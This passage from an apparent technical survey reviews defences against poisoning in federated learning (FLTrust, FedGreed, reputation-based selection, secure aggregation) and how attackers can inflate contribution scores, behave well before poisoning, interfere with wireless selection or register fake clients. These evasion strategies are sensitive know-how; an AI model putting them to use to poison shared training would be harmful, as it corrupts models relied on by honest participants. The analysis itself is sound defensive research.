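Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, which they presented at a security conference in 2021, have the server train on its own data like a client. It starts from the current global model and trains on a small, clean "root" dataset, which produces a reference update U_0. Each client's update U_i then gets a trust score:

s_i = max(0, cos(U_i, U_0)).

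The cosine is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. The server gives no weight to updates with a negative cosine. It rescales all the others to the length of its own update and averages them in proportion to their scores:

global update = Σ s_i × (‖U_0‖/‖U_i‖) × U_i / Σ s_i.

Rescaling removes any advantage from multiplying an update by ten. Unlike clipping, it also enlarges small updates. The server leaves its own update out of the average because 100 examples are too few to train on directly. A model trained only on the root data misclassified 21% of MNIST digits, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

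Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, mostly with 100 clients, of which 20% were malicious. They included an adaptive attack, in which cooperating clients know the defence and search for the most damaging updates. Under attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, FLTrust's error rate was at most four percentage points higher than FedAvg's without an attack. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive attack raised FedAvg's error from 16% to 90%, while FLTrust's error was 20%. FLTrust still worked against the adaptive attack when 40% to 60% of clients were malicious, depending on the dataset. These tests measured overall error and the success of backdoors, not accuracy on one attacked class.

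*Federated Art Chase* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. Ten clients trained only the last layer of a model that already recognised simple sketches with about 97.5% accuracy. Three malicious clients held 64% of all the clients' circles and relabelled them as donuts. After 50 rounds, the model misclassified 12.6% of circles as donuts with FedAvg and 0.8% with FLTrust, close to the normal 0.6%. FLTrust never excluded a client completely, but it gave honest clients an average trust score of 0.41 and malicious ones 0.23, which lowered the malicious share of the total weight from 34% to 19%.

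The model in that test could already recognise circles, so the defence only had to preserve this ability. FLTrust failed when Li and colleagues trained their model from scratch on strongly skewed data. It also did poorly in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026). On CIFAR-10 with ten clients and IID data, its best accuracy without an attack was 76.7%, compared with 91.7% for FedAvg. When 40% of clients sent random updates, its best accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. Several other defences that used trusted data reached 86% to 90% under the same attack, so using trusted data did not in itself cause the failure.

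### FedGreed keeps the updates with the lowest loss

Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *FedGreed*, proposed a filter in August 2025 that does not need to know how many clients are malicious. In each round:

1. The server measures the loss of each client's model on its trusted data and ranks the models from lowest to highest loss.
2. It starts with the best model.
3. It averages in the next model on the list and measures the loss of the new average.
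4. If the loss has fallen, it keeps the new average and repeats step 3. Otherwise it stops.
5. The last average it kept becomes the global model.

For example, suppose each model is one number and the server's loss is its squared distance from 0. Four clients send 1, −2, 3 and 10. The server starts with 1, whose loss is 1. Adding −2 gives an average of −0.5 and a loss of 0.25, so the server keeps −2. Adding 3 would give an average of 0.67 and raise the loss to 0.44, so the server stops at −0.5 without testing 10.

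Stopping at the first increase in loss can miss a better combination. With models of 1, 1.5 and −2, the server would stop at 1, although the average of all three, 0.17, has a loss of only 0.03. Kritharakis and colleagues describe the method as choosing the best of these running averages, but their published algorithm stops at the first increase.

They trained image classifiers with ten clients for 50 rounds and started the attacks in round 10. The next table shows average accuracy from then on, with eight of the ten clients malicious. The malicious clients either flipped all their labels or added random noise to their updates, and did not coordinate.

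| Dataset | Skew of clients' data | No attack | False labels | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | mild | 98.3% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| MNIST | strong | 97.7% | 67.9% | 14.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | mild | 88.7% | 82.7% | 83.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | strong | 83.0% | 52.3% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | mild | 64.0% | 52.5% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | strong | 50.6% | 17.4% | 10.2% |

With false labels, no other method in the comparison exceeded 33% on any dataset. But FedGreed failed against random noise when the data were strongly skewed, even with fewer attackers. On Fashion-MNIST with three malicious clients, its accuracy was 19%, compared with 80% for Multi-Krum, which averages several updates that lie close together. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that when an honest client has few classes, its model's loss on the server's data may be no lower than a noisy model's.

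The server held 5,000 trusted images, about as many as an average client held. The comparison does not include a model trained on those images alone, so it does not show how much the two honest clients contributed.

### What FedGreed guarantees

FedGreed's guarantee requires at least one honest client in each round. Let f be the true loss and f_S the loss on the server's data, and suppose the two never differ by more than δ. FedGreed starts with the model that has the lowest f_S and adds others only if f_S falls further. The new global model x therefore has an f_S no higher than that of any honest client's model x_h, which gives

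f(x) ≤ f_S(x) + δ ≤ f_S(x_h) + δ ≤ f(x_h) + 2δ.

The global model is thus at most 2δ worse than the best honest client's model, no matter how many clients are malicious. Kritharakis and colleagues state that the average squared gradient also stays bounded, for both convex and non-convex losses, but they omit the proofs.

This comparison with a single honest client is weak when data are skewed, because every honest client's own model may be poor. The guarantee also covers only overall loss. Suppose the target population is one of 14 equally common classes. A malicious update could raise the loss on that class by 1 and lower it by 0.1 on each of the other 13. This would reduce the average loss by about 0.02, so FedGreed would rank the update above one that changed nothing.

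### Splitting clients into two groups by loss

In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), the server also ranks models by their loss on its own data. It then splits them into a low-loss and a high-loss group with a standard clustering method and averages the low-loss group. For example, it would put models with losses of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in the low-loss group and those with losses of 2.1 and 2.3 in the high-loss group.

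When five of the ten clients were malicious and the data was IID, the clustering method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 64.9% to 65.5% under the three attacks tested, compared with 67.0% without an attack. On Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, its accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points. With plain averaging, false labels reduced accuracy to 32% to 38% on the three datasets. Multi-Krum matched the clustering method in most tests, but false labels cut its accuracy to 43% on Fashion-MNIST and 50% on MNIST.

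Kritharakis and colleagues left skewed data to future work. The method always divides clients into two sets, so if four honest clients have losses of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.4, it discards the fourth. That client may be the only one with data from a small group. Like the FedGreed study, this one reported only overall accuracy.

### Filtering and resampling

| Method | What the server measures | What it changes | When it takes effect |
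|---|---|---|---|
| UpSampling | average fall in loss on the target population | chance of selection | later rounds |
| Honest score | accuracy on each class, weighted by risk | which updates it averages | same round |
| FLTrust | direction compared with its own update | weight and size of updates | same round |
| FedGreed, clustering | loss on all its data | which updates it averages | same round |

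The filters in the lower three rows work best against poisoning. UpSampling needs several rounds to identify useful clients, and a malicious client it ranks low still takes part occasionally and can send a harmful update. A filter can discard that update on arrival. With filters that evaluate each round separately, behaving well at first also gives a client no advantage in later rounds.

A filter can only counter dropping by giving more weight to the updates that arrive, so it cannot help in rounds without a target update. UpSampling makes those rounds rarer.

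The two approaches could complement each other. On EMNIST with 15 target clients and plain traffic, average target accuracy with UpSampling was 75% under dropping alone but 42% when the attacker added poisoning, even with clipping. A perfect filter would leave only the dropping attack, so combining it with UpSampling should bring accuracy back to about 75%. None of the studies of these filters tested blocked clients or a combination with UpSampling.

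### How much server data is enough

The amount of data depends on what the server measures. Cao and colleagues varied FLTrust's root dataset from 50 to 500 examples on MNIST and found that 100 were enough. More examples reduced errors only slightly. However, the theorem in *FLTrust* needs far more data to give a useful bound. For strongly convex losses, it limits the final error for any number of malicious clients to a multiple of

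σ × √(2/|D_0|) × √(d log 6 + log(3/p)),

where |D_0| is the size of the root dataset, d the number of model parameters, σ a measure of gradient noise and p the accepted chance of failure. Halving this quantity takes four times as much data. With a million parameters and 100 examples, it is about 190σ, too large to explain why FLTrust works in practice.

Measuring accuracy on each class takes more examples. If a server has ten examples of a class and the true accuracy is 50%, its estimate has a standard error of 16 percentage points. With 300 examples per class, as in the honest-score experiments on MNIST, the standard error is about 3 points. On a dataset of personal records, the accuracy and fairness of *GuardFed* (2025), a defense against attacks on both, improved as the server's data grew from 1% to 10% of the total.

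### Missing classes and biased data

Each method makes different mistakes when a class is missing from the evaluation set. In the three-class example, if the set contained no data from C, the honest scores would be 0.26 and 0.205 for the two honest clients and 0.292 for the malicious one. The server would rank the attacker first and the client with the most data from C last.

FLTrust would also undervalue that client. Suppose an update has two numbers, one that affects common classes and one that affects C. If the server has no data from C, its own update might be (1, 0). An ordinary client that sends (1, 0) gets a trust score of 1, while a client that holds mostly C and sends (0.1, 1) gets 0.1. The second client would receive 9% of the weight instead of half. If the server's data covered C and its update were (1, 1), the two clients would get nearly equal weights.

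Cao and colleagues tested the effect of biased root data by drawing more of the 100 root examples from a single class. The table shows the overall error rate when client data is skewed, both with no attack and under the adaptive attack.

| Share of root data from one class | MNIST: no attack | MNIST: adaptive attack | CIFAR-10: no attack | CIFAR-10: adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (unbiased) | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
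| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Moderate bias in the server's data did little harm on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, however, the defence failed against the adaptive attack when 60% of the server's examples came from one class, which left only four or five examples of each other class. Because the table shows overall error, a class could have lost most of its accuracy well before the defence failed as a whole.

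FLTrust's theorem assumes that the server's and all clients' data come from the same distribution, so it does not cover biased data. The defence by Shestakov and colleagues also compares updates with a trusted gradient, but their theorem allows that gradient to differ from the true one. They assume that the squared distance between the two is at most η_0 + η_1‖∇f‖², with η_1 below 1. Their error bound includes a term proportional to η_0 that does not shrink with further training.

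Li and colleagues argue that biased evaluation data do not affect the honest score if the data for the attacked class are clean, because the bias changes honest and malicious scores by similar amounts. If the data for that class are wrong, malicious clients may score higher than honest ones. They tested neither case. Lakas and Ferrag found that validation-set composition had a small effect on VARS-FL, but this result is of limited help here because most of their clients held several classes.

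### Judging updates from unusual clients

Kuznetsov and Wang found that a server can misjudge honest clients with unusual data even when its own data covers every class. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) addresses this by comparing each update with others from the same round. The server measures how much each update changes accuracy on 1,000 examples, subtracts the round's median change and divides by a measure of the typical spread.

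Suppose five updates change accuracy by −0.5, −1, −1.5, −2 and −20 points. A rule that rejects every update that lowers accuracy would reject all five. Relative to the median of −1.5, the fourth update is only 0.7 units of spread lower, while the fifth is 25 units lower, so only the fifth stands out. Comparing updates with the median helps when most honest clients have skewed data, but a single target client among ordinary ones could still look like an outlier.

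An attack on a small class can also be hard to spot in the updates. *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (2025) studied models that detect which radio channels are in use. When attackers targeted one of 16 channels, their updates looked so similar to honest ones that the original defence missed them early in training. Testing each model separately on every channel with a small labelled dataset helped identify the attackers. Some poisoned updates still got through in the early rounds, when honest models also differed widely, and the tests became reliable only as training settled.

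## Attacks that raise malicious clients' chance of selection

Any selection rule that favours some clients also favours any attackers among them. Németh, Lozano and colleagues (2022) warn in their survey *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* that malicious clients can change their behaviour or data to make the server more likely to select them. For example, a rule that favours clients with small updates also favours an attacker who plants a backdoor using a very low learning rate.

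### How up-sampling multiplies malicious clients

UpSampling raises an identified client's selection probability from 1/n to λ/n. If q of the identified clients are malicious, their expected number per round therefore rises from

m × q / n to λ × m × q / n.

With n = 60 clients, m = 10 selected per round, an up-sampling factor of λ = 2 and q = 5 up-sampled malicious clients, the expected number of these malicious clients selected per round rises from 0.83 to 1.67. If the draws are independent, the share of rounds that include at least one of them rises from 58% to 84%. Clipping still limits the size of each update, but these clients send twice as many updates on average.

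Getting onto the server's list is worth more than a factor of λ, because clients off the list take part less often than under random selection. A listed client takes part

λ(n − k_S) / (n − λk_S)

times as often as an unlisted one. With 15 of 60 clients on the list, this is 3 for λ = 2 and 9 for λ = 3. A larger λ would therefore reward an attacker more for getting onto the list. If a malicious client displaces an honest target client, the honest client's participation falls to a third or a ninth of what it was.

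Crude poisoners like those tested by Severi and colleagues get low scores when the server tests each client's own model. They can hide more easily if everyone in a round shares the credit. Suppose a target client's update alone would lower the target loss by 0.6, an ordinary client's would raise it by 0.2, and a clipped poisoned update would raise it by 0.6. If a round's effect is the average of its participants' effects, sharing credit reduces the expected gap between any two clients' scores to

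(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

of its original size, or 8.5% for n = 60 and m = 10. The gap between the poisoner and a target client shrinks from 1.2 to 0.10, which is about as large as the chance variation in a single round. The gap between the poisoner and an ordinary client is only 0.03.

Clipping reduces the damage from a poisoned update but makes the poisoner harder to identify. Without clipping, a poisoned update ten times as large would stand out even with shared credit. It would also lower the credit of the nine other clients in the round by about 0.6 each, so the honest ones would lose rank.

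On EMNIST with shared credit, about ten of the 15 highest-ranked clients at round 30 did not hold the target class. They were 12% of all clients without that class, so if ten poisoners had ranked like ordinary clients, one or two would have made the top 15 by chance.

### Clients that behave well first

*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) warns that attackers may behave well to gain trust and attack later, or give each other good ratings in systems where clients rate one another.

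How long such a client stays trusted depends on how the server averages its record. Suppose it lowers the target loss by 0.05 in each of 20 appearances, then raises it by 0.05 each time. After b harmful appearances, its long-run average is

(20 × 0.05 − b × 0.05) / (20 + b),

which reaches zero only at b = 20. An average over the last five appearances turns negative after three, when it is (2 × 0.05 − 3 × 0.05) / 5 = −0.01. An up-sampled client in the 60-client example takes part in about one round in three, so the long-run average would take about 60 rounds to reach zero and the five-round average would take about nine.

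Credit earned early can last even longer, because the loss usually falls fastest at the start of training. A client earns as much from five appearances at +0.20 as from 20 at +0.05. An attacker can also make its credit last longer by doing less damage each time. At −0.01 per appearance, the client could attack 100 times before its average reached zero.

A client whose average falls to zero may stay on the list, because UpSampling takes the k_S highest-ranked clients. If the list has 15 places and only ten honest target clients are still sending updates, the other five places go to the highest-ranked remaining clients. A former helper with a slightly negative average may still outrank clients that never held the target class.

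A short window, like the one VARS-FL uses, makes a client's average respond faster to harmful updates, but those updates also drop out of the average sooner. If a client sends three helpful updates of +0.05 and two harmful ones of −0.05 in every five, its five-round average stays at +0.01. A short window also makes honest clients' scores noisier. If chance errors are independent, an average of five scores has twice the standard deviation of an average of 20.

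### Requiring good overall and recent behaviour

Wan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, designed a client-selection rule to handle clients that change their behaviour. Two earlier defences judged clients only by their overall record. The new rule compares a client's overall record with its record from the last ten times the server selected it, and uses whichever has the lower share of updates that the server judged harmless.

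If that record contains B harmless and M malicious updates, the server draws the client's selection probability from a Beta distribution, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, with parameters 1 + B and 1 + M. Its mean is

(1 + B) / (2 + B + M).

The next table shows this mean for a client that sends 20 harmless updates and then turns malicious, assuming the server judges every update correctly.

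| Malicious updates so far | Overall record only | Worse of the two records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 92% |
| 3 | 84% | 67% |
| 5 | 78% | 50% |
| 10 | 66% | 8% |

A client that sends 20 malicious updates and then ten harmless ones still has a mean reputation of 34%, because the server uses its overall record, not just its recent one. However, a client that attacks in two of every ten appearances keeps a mean of about 75%.

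The other three parts of the defence examine clients' updates. The first rejects updates that point in nearly the same direction as another client's, because cooperating attackers often send near-copies. The second removes outliers, and the third uses a neural network to correct slightly distorted updates. The server needs no trusted data, but the selection rule depends on how accurately the first two parts label updates. To build up records, the server has every client take part in the first ten rounds, which would be impractical with a large pool of phones.

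Wan and colleagues tested the defence with 50 clients, 15 of them malicious. The attacks included two in which malicious clients cooperated. The next table shows overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 with non-IID data. FedAvg reached 75.5% in this setting without an attack.

| Attack | Full defence | Without the selection rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small coordinated distortions | 73.4% | 72.9% |
| Coordinated reversal of honest updates | 74.0% | 72.5% |
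| False labels | 74.3% | 72.4% |
| Reversed updates, no coordination | 73.4% | 70.1% |

The selection rule added between 0.6 and 3.4 points, so most of the improvement came from the other parts of the defence. The rule was designed for attackers that behave well at first, but none of the tests included such attackers. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the defence weakens when attackers form a majority, and they offer no theoretical guarantee.

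If the outlier detector wrongly labels a target client as malicious, the server discards its update and selects it less often afterwards. When the data were most skewed, the defence's accuracy was within one percentage point of the 54.4% baseline, but Wan and colleagues reported only overall accuracy, which could hide this harm. A server with target data could instead keep the loss-difference score and rank clients by the lower of their long-run and recent averages, though nobody seems to have tested that combination.

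*FLARE* (2025) also includes clients' behaviour over time in its reputation score. It reduces the weight of suspicious clients instead of excluding them, and becomes stricter when it detects more attacks.

### Interference with wireless selection

A server may also select clients for reasons unrelated to their data. In wireless systems, it may prefer clients whose radio channels allow fast transmission with little interference. Lyu, Li and colleagues studied AirTrojan, an attack on this kind of selection, in *Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning Revisited* (IEEE Conference on Communications and Network Security, 2024).

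In the simulation, the server selected 10 to 20 of 100 candidates per round. All candidates had IID data, and two were poisoners. The next table shows how often a backdoor worked when the poisoners took part in every round, when they had to compete for selection, and when they also interfered with the selection process.

| Dataset and aggregation method | Always selected | Ordinary channel-based selection | With interference |
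|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FedAvg | 99% | 16% | 99% |
| MNIST, FLTrust | 91% | 2% | 95–97% |
| Fashion-MNIST, FedAvg | 93% | 11% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, FedAvg | 86% | 10% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, FLTrust | 85% | 10% | 86% |

Lyu and colleagues tested seven aggregation methods on the three datasets. Under ordinary selection, the backdoor succeeded between 2% and 16% of the time in all 21 combinations, and interference raised that rate to at least 85%. Much of the protection had come from the poisoners participating rarely.

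Some aggregation methods resisted attacks on overall accuracy even when malicious clients were selected more often. In one such attack, FedAvg's accuracy on MNIST fell from 92% under ordinary selection to about 15% when the attacker interfered with selection, but accuracy stayed near 96% when the server combined updates using the median.

The interference could also exclude a chosen client, and did so in all 10,000 simulated selections. Excluding a target population's clients this way would have the same effect as dropping their updates, but no expected updates would be missing, because the server would never have selected those clients. Helping an accomplice get selected was less reliable. It almost always worked if the accomplice already ranked about 20th of 100, worked about 80% of the time at 40th, and almost never worked at 100th.

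The clients reported the channel information themselves. Lyu and colleagues mentioned encrypting these reports and checking them for consistency as possible countermeasures, but did not test either.

### How the aggregation rule changes contribution scores

A score can also mislead the server without any attack on it. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*. Two of them had earlier proposed the 2020 method that infers clients' quality from changes between rounds. They tested three scores in simulations with five clients:

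- GTG-Shapley estimates a client's Shapley value by testing only some of the possible orders of joining.
- Leave-one-out measures how much worse the combined model is without the client.
- ADP measures how closely a client's update points in the same direction as the combined update, averaged over time.

The first experiment, on CIFAR-10, compared GTG-Shapley and ADP under five aggregation rules. The share of labels replaced with random ones varied by client, from none to all. The next table shows the ADP scores under four of the rules. The five clients' scores sum to 1, so the average is 0.2. Zeno, one of the rules, keeps the updates that most reduce the loss on trusted data, with a penalty for large updates.

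| Share of labels replaced | FedAvg | FedProx | Zeno | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.211 | 0.188 |
| 25% | 0.213 | 0.214 | 0.217 | 0.190 |
| 50% | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.212 | 0.192 |
| 75% | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.190 | 0.219 |
| 100% | 0.173 | 0.172 | 0.170 | 0.212 |

Under Krum, the two clients with the worst labels had the highest ADP scores. Krum keeps only one update, so ADP compares every client with the one that sent it. A server that used Krum for protection and ADP for selection would therefore have favoured those two clients.

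GTG-Shapley scores did not track label quality under any aggregation rule. With FedAvg, the client with correct labels scored 0.203 and the one with random labels 0.189, but scores varied by about 0.03 between runs. In a separate test with Zeno, the single label-flipping attacker had the highest average score of the five clients, though the differences were again within normal variation.

Pejo and colleagues conclude that the aggregation rule substantially distorts scores. The Krum result supports this, but many other changes are tiny. When clients held very different amounts of data, average ADP scores under FedAvg, FedProx and FedNova (which adjusts for unequal amounts of local training) differed by at most 0.001. They also report a typical error of 0.17 for these scores, which is hard to reconcile with such small differences.

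The loss-difference score is less sensitive to the aggregation rule if the server tests each client's model separately. With shared credit, the server tests only the combined model, so a client can earn credit for a good round even if the aggregation rule discarded its update.

### How far attackers can shift the scores

In the second experiment, one of the five clients tried to raise its own score on Adult, a dataset of census records. The server used FedAvg. The table shows how much the client's score rose on average when it attacked only in the third round and when it attacked repeatedly.

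| Score and clients' data | Third round only | Repeated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, IID | 214% | 2,120% |
| Leave-one-out, non-IID | 210% | 3,862% |
| GTG-Shapley, IID | 103% | 236% |
| GTG-Shapley, non-IID | 58% | 39% |

The largest percentage increases come from scores that started near zero. The 2,120% increase was only 0.0037 in absolute terms. But when all clients have similar scores, a small increase can put an attacker first, and a server that selects by rank would then favour it.

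The attacker needed the server's entire validation set and the other clients' updates before the server combined them. Pejo and colleagues describe this as a worst case, which could arise if the attacker hosted the server or worked with a network operator that could read the traffic. The attack tended to improve the global model, so they question whether it is an attack. The danger for client selection is that a client could use this method to earn trust and then start poisoning. Pejo and colleagues did not test this.

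A second attack lowered another client's score and needed only 1% to 3% of the validation set. In the third round on Fashion-MNIST, the victim's leave-one-out score changed by 0.06 with IID data and 0.08 with non-IID data. The attack worked best when the victim's data were unusual, as a target client's would be. If the server selected clients by such a score, the attacker could push target clients down the ranking without blocking them. But the attacker's own score fell even further, and repeated attacks damaged the global model enough that ordinary monitoring would detect them. The attack also works through the combined model, so it could not directly lower a score that the server calculates from the victim's own model.

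*ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that attackers can inflate their scores with much less information. Malicious clients use a few earlier global models to predict the next one, then send updates that resemble it. They need neither the server's validation data nor other clients' updates. The attack raised malicious clients' scores under five scoring methods, including some that use validation data, while preserving the model's accuracy. Six countermeasures, including adapted versions of Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, were inadequate against it.

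Xu and colleagues did not test the loss-difference score. A client that imitates the global model should score roughly the round's average improvement on target data, which is less than a target client would score but more than a client without the target class would. In the DBPedia example, where ten target clients survive and the list has 15 places, imitators could compete for the other five.

### Self-reported scores, caps and limits

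When clients report their own scores, an attacker only has to send a false number, whereas even a manipulable server-side test requires a convincing update. In Power-of-Choice, which selects m clients from d candidates, a client that always reports the highest loss is selected whenever it is a candidate. This raises its chance of selection by a factor of d/m, or almost 17 with 50 candidates for three places. If ten of 100 clients do this together, at least three of them will be candidates in about 95% of rounds and can fill all three places.

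Self-reporting is still used because it needs no server data. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) describes a defence that selects the clients reporting the highest losses and uses the average reported loss to judge whether the previous round damaged the model. False reports could therefore affect both client selection and the judgement of damage. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) scores the clients' updates, which requires neither self-reports nor validation data. In its free-rider test, one client in five duplicated a small amount of data but did not try to manipulate the score.

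Oort selects clients by random draw, which already limits the advantage a client gains by reporting a false or unusually high loss. Capping utility, for example at the 95th percentile, limits it further. Suppose 99 clients have a utility of 1 and one attacker claims 50. Without a cap, the attacker would win about a third of the draws for a single place. With a cap at 1, it would win 1%. But if more than 5% of clients report the same false value, that value becomes the 95th percentile and the cap no longer limits them.

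Lai and colleagues also removed a client from Oort's preferred list once it had been selected more than ten times. This limit suits pools with thousands of clients. In the 60-client example, an up-sampled target client would reach ten selections after about 30 rounds, so it would soon exclude the clients the server wanted to protect. An attacker with many clients could replace each one as it reached the limit.

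Lai and colleagues tested Oort with randomly changed labels, which gave the affected clients artificially high losses. Oort still did better than random selection at every level of corruption they tried. The affected clients did not cooperate or report false losses, so the test is weak evidence of how Oort would perform under a coordinated attack.

Filling some places at random limits how much of a round an attacker can capture through its scores. *Distribution-Controlled Client Selection to Improve Federated Learning Strategies* (Düsing and Cimiano, 2025) selects ten clients at random, then adds up to five whose data would bring the round's mix of classes closer to a chosen target. If 10% of clients were malicious and captured all five extra places, they would fill an average of about six of the 15 places. In VARS-FL, which has seven ranked places and three random ones, they could fill about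 7.3 of ten by capturing all the ranked places. Under UpSampling with n = 60, k_S = 15 and λ = 2, an attacker would need 15 malicious clients to capture the whole list, which would give it an average of five places in ten. Neither Düsing and Cimiano nor Lakas and Ferrag tested their methods against attackers.

### Fake and compromised clients

All of these limits work better when an attacker cannot create new clients cheaply. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) distinguishes compromised clients, which are genuine clients an attacker has taken over, from fake ones the attacker has registered. Studies of compromised clients typically assume they make up less than 1% of all clients, because breaking into real devices is expensive. Studies of fake clients often assume more than 10%, since one computer can imitate many phones.

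The difference matters for up-sampling. In a pool of 100 with ten places per round and λ = 2, one compromised client on the server's list would fill an average of 0.2 places per round, while ten fake clients would together fill two. Fake clients also benefit from places reserved for newcomers. Oort initially gives 90% of its places to clients it has not tried and reduces this share to about 20% over the first 75 rounds. An attacker who keeps registering new clients could keep filling those places.

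Mozaffari and colleagues consider large applications such as Gboard and Siri well protected against fake accounts, but think systems built on third-party software are more exposed. Fake clients have no real data, which should make it harder for them to score well on a server's test. But an attacker can compromise a few real clients and use their data to generate realistic examples for the fake ones. Mozaffari and colleagues tested this combination as an attack on overall accuracy, in a system that did not select clients by score.

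Organisations can verify one another's identities more easily than a phone application can verify its users. This prevents an attacker from joining as a fake hospital or bank, but a real member can still cheat. In an example from Xu and colleagues, banks divide profits according to their contribution scores, and a bank with poor data could inflate its score to take a larger share.

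## Sampling by contribution when the server sees only summed updates

A client's update can reveal a lot about its data. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) cites attacks that recover recognisable training images from a single update. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates, but it also hides the individual updates that most client scores depend on.

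### How the masks cancel

Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number: 20 for A and B, 35 for A and C, and 12 for B and C. The first client in each pair adds the number to its update and the second subtracts it.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +20, +35 | 59 |
| B | 7 | −20, +12 | −1 |
| C | 1 | −35, −12 | −46 |
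| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server learns that the sum is 12 but cannot work out the separate updates. Real systems mask every number in the update this way.

If C's message never arrives, its masks no longer cancel, and the server gets 58 instead of 11. Clients therefore give each other shares of their keys in advance, and any t participants can rebuild a missing client's masks. A second mask on each update stops the server from unmasking it by falsely reporting the client as missing. If fewer than t clients remain, the server recovers nothing and the round fails. With ten participants and t = 7, an attacker who blocks four of them stops the round.

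A server that sees only the sum of client updates cannot test one client's model, compare the direction of its update with a reference, or clip that update. The honest score, FLTrust and FedGreed all need at least one of these operations. UpSampling can still run if the server gives every client in a round the same credit.

### UpSampling with sums only

Severi and colleagues also tested a server that sees only summed updates. The table gives final target accuracy, averaged over three classes. The attacker cannot read any updates, and the columns differ in whether the server sees individual updates or only their sum.

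| Dataset and target clients | No attack | Dropping, UpSampling: separate updates | Dropping, UpSampling: sums | Dropping and poisoning, UpSampling and clipping: separate updates | Dropping and poisoning, UpSampling and clipping: sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, 9 | 71% | 81% | 73% | 71% | 59% |
| EMNIST, 12 | 80% | 87% | 81% | 79% | 64% |
| EMNIST, 15 | 84% | 90% | 87% | 79% | 69% |
| FashionMNIST, 15 | 76% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 82% |
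| DBPedia, 15 | 67% | 92% | 89% | 83% | 80% |

Against dropping alone, seeing only summed updates instead of individual ones lowered accuracy by at most 8 points, and average accuracy still ended above normal. On DBPedia's class 1, dropping cut accuracy from 87% to 32%, and UpSampling raised it to 96%. When the attacker also poisoned, seeing only sums lowered accuracy by 3 to 15 points, with the largest losses on EMNIST.

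The server now has the same information as the attacker, so the two are likely to rank clients similarly. The attacker then blocks the clients at the top of the server's list. If it blocks five of the ten target clients on the DBPedia list at round 30, the list contains only five of the ten unblocked target clients, and the average round includes 5/3 + 5/9 = 2.2 target updates, below the normal 2.5. Since accuracy ended far above normal, the server probably found most of the other five later in the 300 rounds.

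Recovery is slower when the server finds the helpful clients late. On EMNIST with 15 target clients, average accuracy under the combined dropping and poisoning attack was 51% halfway through training when the server saw only summed updates, compared with 68% when it saw each client's update separately.

The results for EMNIST's class 1 with 15 target clients show why the attacker's knowledge matters as well as the server's. These results are for the combined attack with both defences.

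| Attacker sees | Server sees | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| separate updates | separate updates | 51% |
| global model only | separate updates | 94% |
| global model only | global model only | 84% |

Accuracy is 33 points higher in the last row than in the first because hiding the updates weakened the attacker, who then often blocked the wrong clients. The drop from 94% to 84% is the fair measure of what the server loses when the updates are hidden.

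The study did not test a server that sees only summed updates against an attacker who already knows the target clients. This combination is plausible because a government may not need to read any updates to know which region speaks a language.

The results also assume that clipping still works. Without it, UpSampling left target accuracy at 6% or less in every case. Severi and colleagues do not explain how a server would clip updates it cannot see. Honest clients could clip their own, but a malicious client would skip clipping unless it had to prove cryptographically that its update was within the limit. If several servers add up the updates jointly, they could clip them while doing so.

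### Smaller sums and overlapping groups

A server can get more information from sums over smaller groups of clients, as in FedGT, a group-testing method by Xhemrishi and colleagues. The server sees each group's sum and trains only on the clients it does not identify as malicious. Groups of one would give ordinary federated learning, and a single group of all clients would give full secure aggregation. Xhemrishi and colleagues report that FedGT identified malicious clients on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a skin-image dataset, and clearly outperformed an earlier private defence based on the geometric median.

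Testing smaller groups could also make UpSampling's scores better at distinguishing clients. With 60 clients in randomly chosen groups of ten, the expected gap between two clients' scores is 8.5% of what it would be if the server saw each update separately. Groups of five would raise this to 19%, and pairs to 49%. But in a pair, either client could reveal the other's update by colluding with the server.

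Overlapping groups can also leak updates without collusion. In the three-client example, the pair sums are 11 for A and B, 8 for B and C, and 5 for A and C. The server can calculate A's update as (11 + 5 − 8) / 2 = 4, and the other two in the same way. A designer has to choose groups whose sums do not uniquely determine the clients' updates.

### Scores that clients calculate

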